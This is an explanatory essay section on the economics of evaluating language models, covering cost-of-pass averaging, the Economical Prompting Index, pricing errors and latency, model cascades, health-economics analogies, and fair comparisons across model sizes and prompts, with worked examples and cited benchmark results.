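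A checker's error rate can change with the model it checks. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that wrong answers from stronger models pass fixed checks more often, and recommends remeasuring the error rate whenever the model changes. Adding more language models as judges doesn't reliably fix this, because judges that miss the same errors can make a wrong answer more likely to pass.

### The averaging trap

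Cost-of-pass is defined for a single problem. It can be extended to a benchmark by averaging the cost-of-pass of each problem, or by dividing the mean cost of an attempt by the mean accuracy. Suppose an attempt costs $1 and a model has a 90% chance of solving one problem and a 10% chance of solving another. The first problem has a cost-of-pass of $1.11 and the second $10, so the first method gives $5.56. The second method divides $1 by 50%, which gives $2.

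Both numbers are correct, but they apply to different situations. A user who has to solve both problems will spend $11.11 on average, or $5.56 per problem. A user who tries each problem once and accepts the failures will spend $2 and get one correct answer on average, most likely to the easy problem. If all attempts cost the same, the second user's cost per correct answer is never higher than the first's, and the gap grows as the problems differ more in difficulty.

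Erol and colleagues average over problems, but many others divide overall cost by overall accuracy. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) does this under the name cost-of-pass. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), a study of agents, divides everything spent on a set of tasks, including runs that crashed, by the number of correct results, which is a good measure of what an operator actually paid. By this measure, Claude Haiku was a poor choice despite being the cheapest model per token, because its accuracy on the easiest tasks fell to 22.6% with one way of organising the agent.

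The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions. For AIME 2024, the published averages of Erol and colleagues give:

| Model | Accuracy | Overall cost ÷ overall accuracy | Mean over problems, with expert |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.5% | $0.002 | $15.33 |
| o3-mini | 77.1% | $0.03 | $2.03 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60.8% | $0.07 | $3.41 |
| o1 | 72.5% | $0.72 | $2.85 |

Llama is the best of the four under the first method, with a cost per correct answer about 400 times lower than o1's. It is by far the worst under the second method, because the expert had to solve the 23 of 30 problems that Llama never solved.

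Averaging over problems has its own weakness, because the average depends on the hardest ones. Suppose a model has a 10% success rate on a problem and each attempt costs $1. In eight attempts, it has a 43% chance of never succeeding, and the evaluator would then record an infinite cost or the expert's fee. If it succeeds once, the estimated success rate is 12.5% and the estimated cost is $8, and no number of successes in eight attempts would give the true cost of $10.

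*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on the 1,319 problems of GSM8K with a perfect checker. Trying each problem once solved 81.3% of them, or one for every 1.2 attempts. Retrying each problem until it was solved before moving to the next solved only 33.6% with the same number of attempts, or one for every three, because hard problems used up so many of them. A user with a fixed budget who doesn't need to answer every question should therefore try them all once before retrying the failures.

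## Putting a value on a correct answer

Moving up a frontier increases both accuracy and cost. To decide where to stop, a developer needs to know how much a correct answer is worth. Choosing the configuration with the lowest cost-of-pass, or cost per correct answer, implicitly values a correct answer at exactly that cost, which is 0.033 cents in the worked example. That makes sense if the user can spot a wrong answer for free and try again. Most wrong answers do more harm than requiring another try, so other metrics let the user set the value.

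### The Economical Prompting Index

McDonald and colleagues tested their six prompting techniques in order to try out a metric of their own, the Economical Prompting Index (EPI):

EPI = A × e^(−C × T)

A is the accuracy, from 0 to 1, and T is the average number of tokens per query, input and output together. C is the user's "cost concern". If C is zero, the EPI equals the accuracy. Otherwise, each extra token lowers the EPI by the same percentage. The paper suggests a C of 0.00025 for slight concern, 0.0005 for typical commercial use, 0.001 where resources are tight and 0.002 for very cost-sensitive users. At 0.0005, every additional 1,000 tokens lower the EPI by 39%.

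The table applies the formula to the published GSM8K averages over ten models:

| Technique | Tokens | No concern | Slight | Moderate | Major |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Self-consistency, three answers | 773 | **0.95** | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Reason first | 257 | 0.89 | **0.83** | **0.78** | 0.53 |
| Thread of Thought | 349 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Plain prompt | 218 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.77 | **0.56** |
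| Tree of Thoughts, in one prompt | 375 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| System 2 Attention | 354 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.34 |

Thread of Thought asks the model to work through the question in manageable parts, and System 2 Attention has it remove opinions first. Both are dominated here, as is Tree of Thoughts, so rejecting them doesn't require an exchange rate. The index matters for the other three. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, self-consistency led a single pass of reasoning by 0.83 to 0.79, averaged over four datasets, but fell behind at C = 0.00008, only a third of the level for slight concern.

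The index can't compare models of different sizes, because a token count doesn't reflect size. In the worked example, the large zero-shot configuration costs ten times as much as the small one, but its EPI is a third higher at every level of concern. The index therefore ranks the large model higher even for a user who cares about little except money. McDonald and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't account for differences in pricing.

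C is also measured in an unintuitive unit, the fraction of the score lost per token. Few users could estimate this for their own business, and its value in money depends on the model's price. For a prompt with 80% accuracy, C = 0.0005 means the user would pay at most about 0.13 cents to avoid an error at the small model's input price, and ten times as much at the large model's.

The exponential penalty is also too harsh for models that reason at length. At moderate concern, a model that is always right but uses 10,000 tokens scores 0.007, while a model that is right 1% of the time and uses 250 tokens scores 0.009. McDonald and colleagues considered a linear penalty, A − C × T, but rejected it because doubling the tokens could lower the score by as little as 26%. However, providers charge in proportion to the number of tokens, so the linear penalty is the one that fits their pricing.

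### A saving of nearly $2 million a year

The paper's first case study describes a hypothetical customer-service company that handles a million queries a day with GPT-4, at $45 per million tokens. The company considers switching from a reason-first prompt, with 257 tokens and 89% accuracy, to a plain one with 137 tokens and 86% accuracy. The paper puts the saving at $134,700 a year, but its own inputs give $1.97 million, because using 120 fewer tokens on each of a million queries saves 120 million tokens, or $5,400, a day.

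The switch could still be a mistake, because it produces 30,000 more wrong answers a day and saves the company only 18 cents for each one. If one wrong answer in twenty led to a $5 support call, the average error would cost 25 cents and the company would lose money. The EPI favours the plain prompt whenever C is above 0.00029, but a manager who saw only that threshold would have no reason to ask what an error costs.

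The token counts are also doubtful. The two accuracies and the 257 tokens match the GSM8K averages, but the plain prompt averaged 218 tokens on GSM8K. With that figure, the saving falls to about $640,000 a year, or 6 cents per extra error.

### The price of error

Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, state the exchange rate in dollars. Their price of error is the most a user would pay to avoid one wrong answer. The price of latency is what the user would pay to get an answer one second sooner, and the price of abstention is what the user would pay to avoid one refusal to answer. The reward for a query is

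reward = −(cost + price of latency × seconds + price of error, if wrong + price of abstention, if unanswered)

The reward is always negative, and the best configuration is the one whose average is closest to zero. If latency doesn't matter and the model always answers, the average loss per query is

cost + price of error × (1 − accuracy)

The table gives this loss per 1,000 queries in the worked example, with the lowest in each column in bold:

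| Configuration | Error costs $0.005 | $0.009 | $0.05 | $1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Small, zero-shot | **$2.20** | $3.80 | $20.20 | $400.20 |
| Small, eight examples | $2.50 | **$3.70** | $16.00 | $301.00 |
| Small, with reasoning | $5.20 | $6.08 | $15.10 | $224.10 |
| Large, zero-shot | $3.00 | $3.80 | **$12.00** | $202.00 |
| Large, eight examples | $10.80 | $11.44 | $18.00 | **$170.00** |

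The choice changes where the extra cost of the next configuration equals the value of the errors it avoids. Adding eight examples to the small model's prompt costs 0.08 cents per query and avoids an error on one query in ten, so it is worth doing if an error costs more than 0.8 cents. The same division gives the other thresholds:

- below $0.008, the small model with a zero-shot prompt
- from $0.008 to $0.01, the small model with eight examples
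- from $0.01 to $0.20, the large model with a zero-shot prompt
- above $0.20, the large model with eight examples

The developer doesn't need a precise figure, because any estimate between 1 and 20 cents leads to the same choice. For this reason, Zellinger and Thomson recommend repeating the calculation over a range of prices. A developer who can't put a dollar figure on an error may still be able to compare its cost with a familiar one. *DATUM* (2026), which describes a system for spatial reasoning, expresses the cost of a missed error as a multiple of the cost of a human review and plots the results for multiples from 1 to 200.

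A price of latency can add more to the cost of an answer than the tokens do. On the processor assumed earlier, the small model takes about 8 seconds to answer with reasoning when it serves one user. If that user's time is worth $30 an hour, the wait costs 6.7 cents, 16 times as much as the tokens.

### Estimating the price

Zellinger and Thomson work through an estimate for medical diagnosis. They assume that a malpractice suit costs $500,000, that two thirds of suits follow a real error, that one diagnosis in 100,000 leads to a suit and that one in 100 is wrong. The chance that a wrong diagnosis leads to a suit is then

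(2/3 × 1/100,000) ÷ (1/100) = 1/1,500

and multiplying by $500,000 gives $333 per error. (The paper also gives the estimate as "about $1,000".) Either figure is far above 20 cents, so the threefold difference wouldn't affect the choice in the worked example.

But the $333 per error covers only the cost of lawsuits, so it leaves out harm to patients who never sue. The paper defines the user as the organisation that deploys the model, and an organisation that counts only its own losses may choose a cheaper configuration than the people who rely on its answers would want.

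### Reasoning models and cascades

Zellinger and Thomson ran three reasoning and three non-reasoning models on 500 of the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark to find how much an error must cost to justify using an expensive model. The reasoning models made far fewer mistakes but cost 10 to 100 times as much per query and took up to 10 times as long.

When latency was ignored, the reasoning models were better on average once an error cost more than $0.20, though the paper's abstract gives $0.01. Even $0.20 is a low threshold, since five minutes spent redoing the work after an error costs more than that at any wage above $2.40 an hour. The threshold was considerably higher when waiting had a cost. Reasoning models were generally better above $10 per error if a minute's wait cost up to $5, and above $100 if it cost $10.

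The $0.20 figure comes from comparing the two groups' averages, but buyers choose between individual models. The reasoning models' output prices ranged from $0.88 per million tokens for Qwen3-235B to $8 for o3 and DeepSeek-R1, so the threshold for the cheapest one could be quite different.

The second experiment tested cascades, in which a first model answers and a second takes over if the first model's confidence is below a cut-off. The first model was Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 405B or GPT-4.1, and the second was always Qwen3-235B. The researchers measured confidence by asking the first model whether its answer was correct and reading the probability it gave to "yes". They chose the cut-off on 250 problems and tested it on 250 others.

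When latency was ignored, sending everything straight to Qwen3 was generally better than using a cascade once an error cost more than $0.10. The worked example shows why such thresholds are low. If the small zero-shot configuration passed half its queries to the large one, and together they got 75% right, a query would cost 0.12 cents instead of 0.20, but there would be five more errors per 100 queries. The large model alone would be better for anyone willing to pay more than 1.6 cents to avoid an error. Counting latency favours cascades, since the first model is faster. With latency priced at $0.50 a minute the threshold rose to $10, and at $10 a minute it rose to $1,000.

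The cascade that began with Llama 3.1 405B was an exception. It beat Qwen3 alone in most of the scenarios, even with errors at $10,000 each, although this Llama model did worse on its own than the 70B version. Zellinger and Thomson explain this with a formula for a cascade's error rate. Let d be the share of queries that the first model passes on. Then

error rate = (1 − d) × first model's error rate + d × second model's error rate + S − F

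F is the covariance between the first model passing a query on and being wrong about it. S is the covariance between the first model passing a query on and the second model being wrong about it. Both would be zero if the first model passed queries on at random. F is large when the first model passes on the queries it would have got wrong. Llama 3.1 405B had the highest F of the three.

This result needs some caution because the same Llama model also marked the answers, which may have made its judgements of its own work look better than they were. Zellinger and Thomson expect this effect to be small because the model was given the correct solutions when marking. The test set is also too small to give a reliable ranking when the price of an error is very high. At $10,000 per error, one extra mistake in 250 problems adds $40 to the average loss per query, so the ranking may depend on one or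 two answers.

The experiment was also an unfavorable test of cascades in general, because all three first models had higher list prices than Qwen3 and could save money only by writing less. The paper's advice to use the most powerful model available for meaningful human work is sound where an error costs dollars, but it doesn't follow for a service that sorts millions of messages, where an error might cost a fraction of a cent.

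### The same problem in health economics

Health services have long had to decide how much to pay for a better result. They often measure results in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health. The incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER) is the extra cost of a treatment divided by the extra QALYs it brings.

*Cost-Utility Analysis of Venous Thromboembolism Prophylaxis Strategies*, which compares ways to prevent blood clots after hip and knee replacements, describes the procedure. Analysts rank the options by cost, remove any that are dominated or that a combination of two others would beat, and calculate the ICER of each remaining option relative to the one before it. In the worked example, this removes only the small model with reasoning. The ICERs between the remaining options are 0.8 cents, 1 cent and 20 cents per additional correct answer, the same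 as the thresholds calculated above.

The analysis also describes net monetary benefit, which is the number of QALYs multiplied by the value of one QALY, minus the cost. For answers, the equivalent is price of error × accuracy − cost. This exceeds the reward by the same amount for every configuration, so both measures rank the configurations identically.

Net benefit also avoids a weakness of ratios. *Cost-Effectiveness of a Home Based Intervention for Secondary Prevention of Readmission*, an Australian study of heart patients, prefers net benefit to the ICER when the ICER is negative or when the difference in cost or effect could be zero. This applies to ten-chain voting, for which Sypherd and colleagues measured a 0.4-point gain that may really have been zero. If an error costs 10 cents, a 0.4-point gain is worth 0.04 cents per query, and if the true gain is zero, voting only adds cost.

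Health economists still have to choose the value of a QALY. The Australian study used A$50,000. Brazil had not defined a threshold, so *Cost-effectiveness of early intervention in psychosis in low- and middle-income countries* followed a World Health Organization recommendation of one to three times the country's economic output per person. England's medicines assessor, NICE, recently raised its threshold, and the industry estimates that this has improved access to new medicines (Marshall, 2026, *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*).

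In the same way, a developer could set one price of error as a policy for the whole organisation. But QALYs are designed to make different treatments comparable, and correct answers have no such common scale. A price that suits questions about opening hours would be much too low for questions about drug doses.

### METR's expenditure-adjusted score

The reward ranks configurations. METR's expenditure-adjusted score ranks models, and allows each one to spend whatever suits it best. It is the score that a free system would need for the user to be indifferent between that system and the model at its best level of spending. METR defines it for any utility function, which is a rule for how much the user values each combination of score and cost. If every error costs the same, it reduces to

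adjusted score = highest value of (accuracy − cost per query ÷ price of error)

At a price of error of 5 cents, the large model does best with a zero-shot prompt. Its cost of 0.2 cents per query is worth four percentage points, so its adjusted score is 76%. The table gives the scores at the four prices used earlier, with the best configuration for each model:

| Price of error | Small model | Large model |
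|---:|---:|---:|
| $0.005 | 56.0% (zero-shot) | 40.0% (zero-shot) |
| $0.009 | 58.9% (examples) | 57.8% (zero-shot) |
| $0.05 | 69.8% (reasoning) | 76.0% (zero-shot) |
| $1 | 77.6% (reasoning) | 83.0% (examples) |

As errors become more expensive, the adjusted scores approach each model's highest accuracy. This linear form is very close to the version of the EPI that McDonald and colleagues rejected. If all tokens had the same price, their C would be the price of a token divided by the price of an error.

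### When some errors cost more than others

All these calculations assume that every error costs the same. Suppose instead that an error costs $100 on the 10 of every 1,000 queries that are about drug doses, and half a cent on the other 990. The average price of error is about $1, so the formula would send every query to the large model with eight examples, for a total loss of about $171.

If software can recognise the drug questions, the developer can send the other 990 queries to the small zero-shot configuration, which cuts the total to about $162 and the token bill from $10 to 30 cents. Nearly all the remaining loss comes from the ten drug questions, at $16 each. If a pharmacist could answer them for $5 each, having the model decline them would reduce the total to about $52, a far larger saving than any choice of model or prompt gives here.

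In general, a model should answer only if

chance of being right > 1 − price of abstention ÷ price of error

which is 95% for the drug questions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, propose stating the penalty in the question itself. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and an error −L, the model should answer when its chance of being right is above L/(1 + L). Ordinary accuracy sets L to zero, so guessing always pays. On a set of factual questions, o4-mini scored slightly higher than GPT-5-mini, even though more than three quarters of its answers were wrong and GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors by abstaining. When the instructions stated the scoring rule and told the models to guess, GPT-5-mini was the more accurate.

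*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives each of 15,000 questions a separate penalty for a wrong answer. To set the penalties, several language models compared the questions in groups of four and picked those where a wrong answer would do the most and the least harm. The penalties range from 0.07 to 104.7, with a median of 2, where a correct answer is worth 1. Half the questions rest on a false premise or lack necessary information, so the model being tested should decline to answer them.

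GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly, compared with 62% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. But Gemini declined 92% of the unanswerable questions and Sol only 62%, and Gemini scored 0.82 on a utility scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.73 for Sol. Similarly, turning reasoning on in MiMo V2.5 raised its accuracy on answerable questions from 60% to 74%, but the share of unanswerable questions it declined fell from 82% to 58%, and its utility fell from 0.75 to 0.69. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have paid for extra tokens that made the system less useful.

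The costs are rough. Lei and colleagues set the median at 2 by assumption, and the ranking by severity agreed only moderately with that of 25 human judges (a correlation of 0.71). The results also depend on half the questions being unanswerable, which would be unusual for a real service. The benchmark leaves out the cost of running the models, so a developer would have to subtract that separately.

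### Catastrophes and near-perfect reliability

Very rare and very costly errors are harder to account for. Suppose one kind of mistake would cost $10 million, and a configuration made no such mistake on 1,000 test questions. That result is consistent with a true error rate as high as 0.3%, so the expected loss could be anywhere from zero to $30,000 per query. The reward formula still applies in principle, but no benchmark of ordinary size can measure the error rate precisely enough to use it.

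Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, leave safety violations out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%. They treat safety as a hard constraint that a system must meet before its other scores matter. Aviation regulators similarly set a target of at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. A developer with such a constraint would apply it first, then use the price of error to choose among the configurations that pass.

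Going from 95% to 100% accuracy can also be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%, as METR notes. This happens when many answers must all be right. If a job has 100 steps and any mistake ruins the result, a model with 99% accuracy per step completes 37% of jobs and one with 99.9% completes 90%, assuming mistakes are independent. Raising accuracy from 80% to 84%, the large model's gain from examples, would be worthless here because practically no job would succeed either way.

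One remedy is to count "nines" of reliability, −log₁₀(1 − accuracy), so that 99% scores 2 and 99.9% scores 3. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) argue in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that the choice between accuracy and nines depends on what the user values. Nines are hard to measure, since a configuration with no errors on a finite test gets an infinite score.

The most accurate model isn't always the cheapest way to complete a task, even when the task allows no errors. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) estimates the cost of solving a disk-moving puzzle with more than a million steps, with voting at each step to correct mistakes. Among the proprietary models compared, GPT-4.1-nano had the lowest price per token and o3-mini made the fewest errors per step, but GPT-4.1-mini had by far the lowest expected cost, because correcting its extra errors by voting cost less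 than using a more accurate model.

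## What makes a comparison across model sizes fair

A larger model usually answers more questions correctly than a smaller one given the same prompt, but it usually costs more to run. A fair comparison holds constant whichever resource is limited in the situation it is meant to inform. A customer with a fixed budget should compare models at equal dollar cost, while a phone manufacturer should compare models that fit in the same amount of memory.

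In the worked example, the large model scores 80% with a zero-shot prompt. The table gives the best score the small model can reach without using more of one resource than the large model does:

| Held equal | Large model, zero-shot | Best small configuration within that limit | Gap |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Tokens per query | 250 | Zero-shot, 60% | 20 points |
| FLOPs per query | 40 trillion | With reasoning, 78% | 2 points |
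| Dollars per 1,000 queries | $2.00 | Eight examples, 70% | 10 points |
| Latency for a single user | 2 seconds | Eight examples, 70% | 10 points |
| Memory for the weights | 160 GB | With reasoning, 78% | 2 points |

The last two rows assume two bytes per parameter and the processor from earlier sections, with enough memory for the large model. The large model scores higher in every comparison, but its lead ranges from 2 to 20 points.

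### What each matching rule is good for

Comparing models of different sizes at equal token counts favours the larger one, because it does more computation per token. *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (2026) tested models of 3 and 7 billion parameters on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, with three retrieved passages in the prompt. The larger model's median answer was 2 tokens long and the smaller one's was 12, but the larger model took 50 seconds per query, compared with 22 for the smaller one, and used 2.3 times as much energy. Both answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly under a lenient marking rule, but under a strict one the larger model scored 74% and the smaller 31%, largely because the larger one answered concisely.

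Comparing models at equal FLOPs suits a researcher who wants to know which model is more accurate for a given amount of computation, regardless of prices or hardware. But FLOPs predict waiting time poorly. The small model with reasoning uses fewer operations than the large model without it, yet a single user would wait four times as long for its answer.

Comparing models at equal dollar cost is right for a customer deciding what to buy today, but it is weak evidence about the models themselves. On the 200 problems in Du and colleagues' OckBench, Qwen3.6-27B solved 52.0% and its output cost $35.40, while the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B solved 67.5% for $12.30. The 27-billion-parameter model wrote about twice as many tokens, but Wani and colleagues' server comparison showed that its cloud price was also seven times that of another model with similar running costs. At a seventh of the price,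 its OckBench output would have cost about $5.

Comparing models at equal latency makes sense when there is a deadline, but it can hide a difference in hardware. *Enhancing SLMs for Sustainable Code Optimization in Radio-Astronomy* (2026) let a 7-billion-parameter model write as many programs as it could in the time that a 32-billion-parameter model took for one run. The small model ran on one NVIDIA A100, while the large one ran on four because it didn't fit on one. If the models had been given equal total GPU time instead, the small model would have had four times as long.

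On a laptop or phone, memory often determines which models can be used. Caminha, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs and Prompting Strategies for Automated Hardware Diagnosis from Textual User-Reports*, tested 27 open models on 853 descriptions of computer problems, using four kinds of prompt. The models had to name the faulty component. With each weight compressed to about four bits, their measured memory use ranged from 2.8 to 46.2 gigabytes. The researchers plotted a frontier of model size against F1, an accuracy measure for uneven categories, and recommended two models of 1 and 2 billion parameters for devices with little memory. But the frontier leaves out answer length, so a model that reasons first appears to need no more computation than one of the same size that only names the component.

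The key-value cache also takes up memory, and it grows as the model writes. According to *Not All Bits Are Equal* (2025), reasoning models below about 8 billion parameters generally gain more when developers use extra memory for the weights, either by choosing a larger model or by storing each weight more precisely. Larger models gain more when developers use it for longer reasoning or several parallel answers.

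### Two Qwen models on OckBench

Qwen3.5-9B solved 21.5% of the OckBench problems and wrote 116,200 tokens per problem on average. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters, solved 67.5% with 26,200. Du and colleagues call this an "Overthinking Tax" and argue that small models can end up more expensive because they write so much. Whether this one did depends on the measure:

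| Measure | 9B | 397B-A17B | Which is higher |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Output tokens per problem | 116,200 | 26,200 | Small, 4.4 times |
| Trillions of operations, active parameters | 2,090 | 890 | Small, 2.3 times |
| Trillions of operations, total parameters | 2,090 | 20,800 | Large, 10 times |
| Memory for weights, two bytes each | 18 GB | 794 GB | Large, 44 times |
| Output cost of all 200 problems | $3.50 | $12.30 | Large, 3.5 times |
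| Output cost per correct answer | 8.1 cents | 9.1 cents | Large, 1.1 times |

Only active parameters take part in the arithmetic, so the small model did more computation. The figure based on total parameters is closer to a measure of how much memory the model occupies and for how long, which matters to whoever owns the hardware.

At the prices Du and colleagues used, the small model was cheaper both in total and per correct answer, so their costs do not support the claim about expense in this case. The small model was still a poor choice. The large model solved 92 more problems for another $8.80, or 9.6 cents per extra problem, which is worth paying if an error costs more than that. Gemma 4 31B, from a different family, solved 41.5% of the problems for $0.30, so it dominates Qwen3.5-9B on both cost and accuracy.

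The averages also depend heavily on mathematics, where the small model wrote 200,300 tokens per problem and solved 9%. On science questions it wrote 37,300 tokens per problem and solved 50%, and its lead in the amount of arithmetic performed shrank from 3.0 times to 1.6 times. Du and colleagues ran the models at a temperature of zero where they could, which may have made the small one more likely to get stuck repeating itself. The results therefore compare two configurations, and different settings might narrow the gap.

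### Several small answers against one large one

In the worked example, ten zero-shot answers from the small model use as many FLOPs as one from the large model. Whether ten answers with 60% accuracy are more useful than one with 80% accuracy depends on how the questions differ and who picks the answer.

Suppose the small model always solves 40% of the questions, has an even chance on each of another 40% and never solves the remaining 20%. Its average accuracy is 60%. If a perfect checker picks from ten answers to each question, accuracy rises to 80%, the same as the large model's. Without a checker, a user who picks at random still gets 60%.

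Now suppose the checker accepts a fifth of the wrong answers, and the user takes the first answer it accepts. On the even-chance questions, each attempt has a 50% chance of being right and a 10% chance of being wrong but accepted, so the accepted answer is right five times out of six. Overall accuracy is 40% + 40% × 5/6, or 73%. Further attempts can't raise this figure, and they make the checker more likely to accept a wrong answer to a question the model can't solve.

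Two studies from 2024 made the case for small models. Hassid, Remez and colleagues (2024), in *The Larger the Better?*, compared Code Llama models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. An answer from the largest took 10.4 times the FLOPs of one from the smallest and 14.2 times as long, so the smallest got 10 attempts at equal FLOPs and 14 at equal time. To estimate the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, they generated a larger number n, counted the c correct ones and calculated

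1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If 2 answers out of 10 are correct, for example, five attempts would succeed 78% of the time. On two sets of short Python problems, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models beat the larger ones at every budget, by 5 to 15 points at the smaller budgets. On harder problems, the 13-billion-parameter model was still competitive, but the smallest fell behind as the budget grew.

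In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled up to 10,000 attempts per problem. At equal FLOPs, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 solved more problems in at least one attempt than the 70-billion-parameter version on two sets of word problems and one of formal proofs, but the larger model was almost always better on competitive programming. On real software issues, five attempts per issue by DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 29.6% for $10.80, while one attempt by Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

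These results count a problem as solved if any attempt was right, which assumes a perfect checker to pick out the right answer. Without one, the small model's advantage mostly disappeared. When Hassid and colleagues ranked the small model's answers by the probability a model assigned to them, the top answer was worse than a single answer from a larger model with the same budget. On a set of mathematics problems, going from 100 attempts to 10,000 raised the share that Llama 3 8B solved at least once from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the share for which voting or a trained scoring model picked the right answer rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

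Software tests can also pass wrong programs. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, collected programs that passed a benchmark's ordinary tests and ran them on a much more thorough set. Weaker models' programs failed the thorough tests more often. If a strong model's single answer is right more often than a weak model's answers that pass the check, as in the example with 80% against 73%, the weak model can't catch up however many attempts it makes. Several of the models they tested could never have matched GPT-4o through repeated attempts. When Stroebl and colleagues also subtracted a penalty for each wrong program that passed, the best number of attempts was often below ten even if computation was free, and sometimes zero.

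### Attention favours large models, idle hardware small ones

The FLOPs rule can also flatter small models that write long answers. Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Kinetics*, add the cost of attention and of reading the key-value cache from memory. For a long answer to a short prompt, their formula reduces to

cost ≈ 2PL + (r + I) × D × L²

where P is the number of active parameters, L the number of tokens written and D the size of the cache per token. The constant r reflects the arithmetic in attention, and I is the number of operations a processor could perform in the time it takes to fetch one number from memory. Because L is squared in the second term, doubling the length of an answer quadruples that part of the cost.

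Small models have large key-value caches for their size. Qwen3-0.6B needs 3.5 gigabytes to cache 32,000 tokens, almost three times as much as its weights, while the 32-billion-parameter version needs only 8 gigabytes. In this family, doubling the parameters enlarges the cache by 18%. Counting parameters alone, generating 8,000 tokens with the 14-billion-parameter model takes about as many resources as generating 24,000 with the 4-billion-parameter model. When attention accounts for most of the resources used, the smaller model can generate only about 9,000 tokens for the same resources, which leaves it little room to make up for its size by generating more reasoning tokens.

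On competition mathematics, Sadhukhan and colleagues found that extra computation was best used on a larger model up to about 14 billion parameters, and beyond that size on longer reasoning or more attempts. In another model family the threshold was 7 billion. Their test of repeated attempts assumes a perfect checker. The result also depends on full attention, where computation grows with the square of the text's length. If each token attends to only a limited number of earlier ones, that squared growth disappears and small models become competitive again.

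The formula leaves out the time spent fetching the weights, which is negligible per query in a data centre's large batches. For one user on a personal computer, fetching takes up most of the total time, but several answers generated in parallel can share it. The small model in the worked example could generate ten zero-shot answers in parallel in about 0.2 seconds, the same time it needs for one, while the large model would take 2 seconds.

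Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026), in *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, measured this effect with Qwen2.5-Coder models. The software ran each program on tests supplied with the problem and picked one that passed, and the researchers marked it with other tests where they could. The last column is a separate experiment, in which a compressed version of the 7-billion-parameter model had to write its own tests:

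| Benchmark | 32B, one attempt | 7B, eight attempts | Speed of 7B relative to 32B | Compressed 7B, fifty attempts, own tests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MBPP+ | 77.9% | 77.8% | 2.0 times | 78.6% |
| HumanEval+ | 85.1% | 89.4% | 2.2 times | 83.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | 27.1% | 27.5% | 5.9 times | 28.0% |
| BigCodeBench | 56.6% | 62.7% | 1.3 times | 53.5% |

If all answers were equally long, eight attempts from the small model would take 1.75 times as many floating-point operations (FLOPs) as one from the large model. At equal FLOPs, the small model would have had only four attempts. Yet it finished all eight sooner than the large model finished one, and it needed less than a quarter of the memory.

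Accuracy here also depended on the checker. On BigCodeBench, fifty attempts by the compressed model scored 67.9% with the supplied tests and 53.5% with the model's own tests, which often failed to separate correct programs from incorrect ones. On LiveCodeBench, 57% of the tasks had no correct program among 500 attempts, so a better checker would not have helped with those.

The speeds in the table come from an NVIDIA B200, a data-centre processor with a lot of spare arithmetic capacity. On Apple laptop chips, four attempts by a heavily compressed 27-billion-parameter model were slower than its uncompressed original on an M3 Max but about 1.6 times as fast on an M5 Pro. All of this evidence concerns short programs, which take little compute to test. The case for generating many answers with a small model is much weaker when nobody can check the answers.

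### One prompt for all models, or the best for each

Giving every model the same prompt removes one difference between them, so any gap in the scores should come from the models. HELM's simple, generic prompts are also meant to encourage models that work without "model-specific incantations". The argument for using the best prompt for each model is that a company would normally adjust its prompt before deploying a model, so the tuned score is closer to the one it would see in use.

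The choice affects small models most. Aali and colleagues compared HELM's standard prompt with the best of the prompts they tried, averaged over seven benchmarks:

| Model | Standard prompt | Best prompt | Gain in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| o3 Mini | 70.9% | 73.2% | 2.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8% | 69.8% | 5.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2% | 64.2% | 7.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.8% | 60.4% | 12.6 |

Tuning the prompts cut Llama's lead over Qwen, which has about an eighteenth as many parameters, from 9.4 points to 3.8. Qwen moved slightly ahead on three benchmarks, though by margins too small to be sure of. Tuning also changed the order of the top models. On a test of medical calculations, o3 Mini led Claude by 34.0% to 21.0% with the standard prompt and trailed by 34.7% to 35.3% with the best prompts. But tuning doesn't always narrow gaps. On GPQA, the gap between the same two models widened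 from 0.6 points to 4.3.

Much of this comes from reasoning. The standard prompt didn't ask for any, but o3 Mini reasons without being told to, while the other models answered directly. An evaluator who wants to isolate the effect of the model should therefore check that the models respond to the shared prompt in comparable ways. A simple remedy is to ask all of them to reason.

The best-prompt scores are also biased, because Aali and colleagues took the highest test score among five prompts, and the highest of several noisy scores tends to be a little too high. Developers have to choose a prompt before seeing the test results, and one who used the most elaborate search method, MIPROv2, would have cut Llama's MMLU-Pro score from 64.7% to 56.5%. It would be fairer to choose each model's prompt on separate questions, with the same search budget for every model, and then run the test once. Aali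 and colleagues also warn that developers could game leaderboards through prompt tuning unless evaluators standardise the prompts or report how much searching they did.

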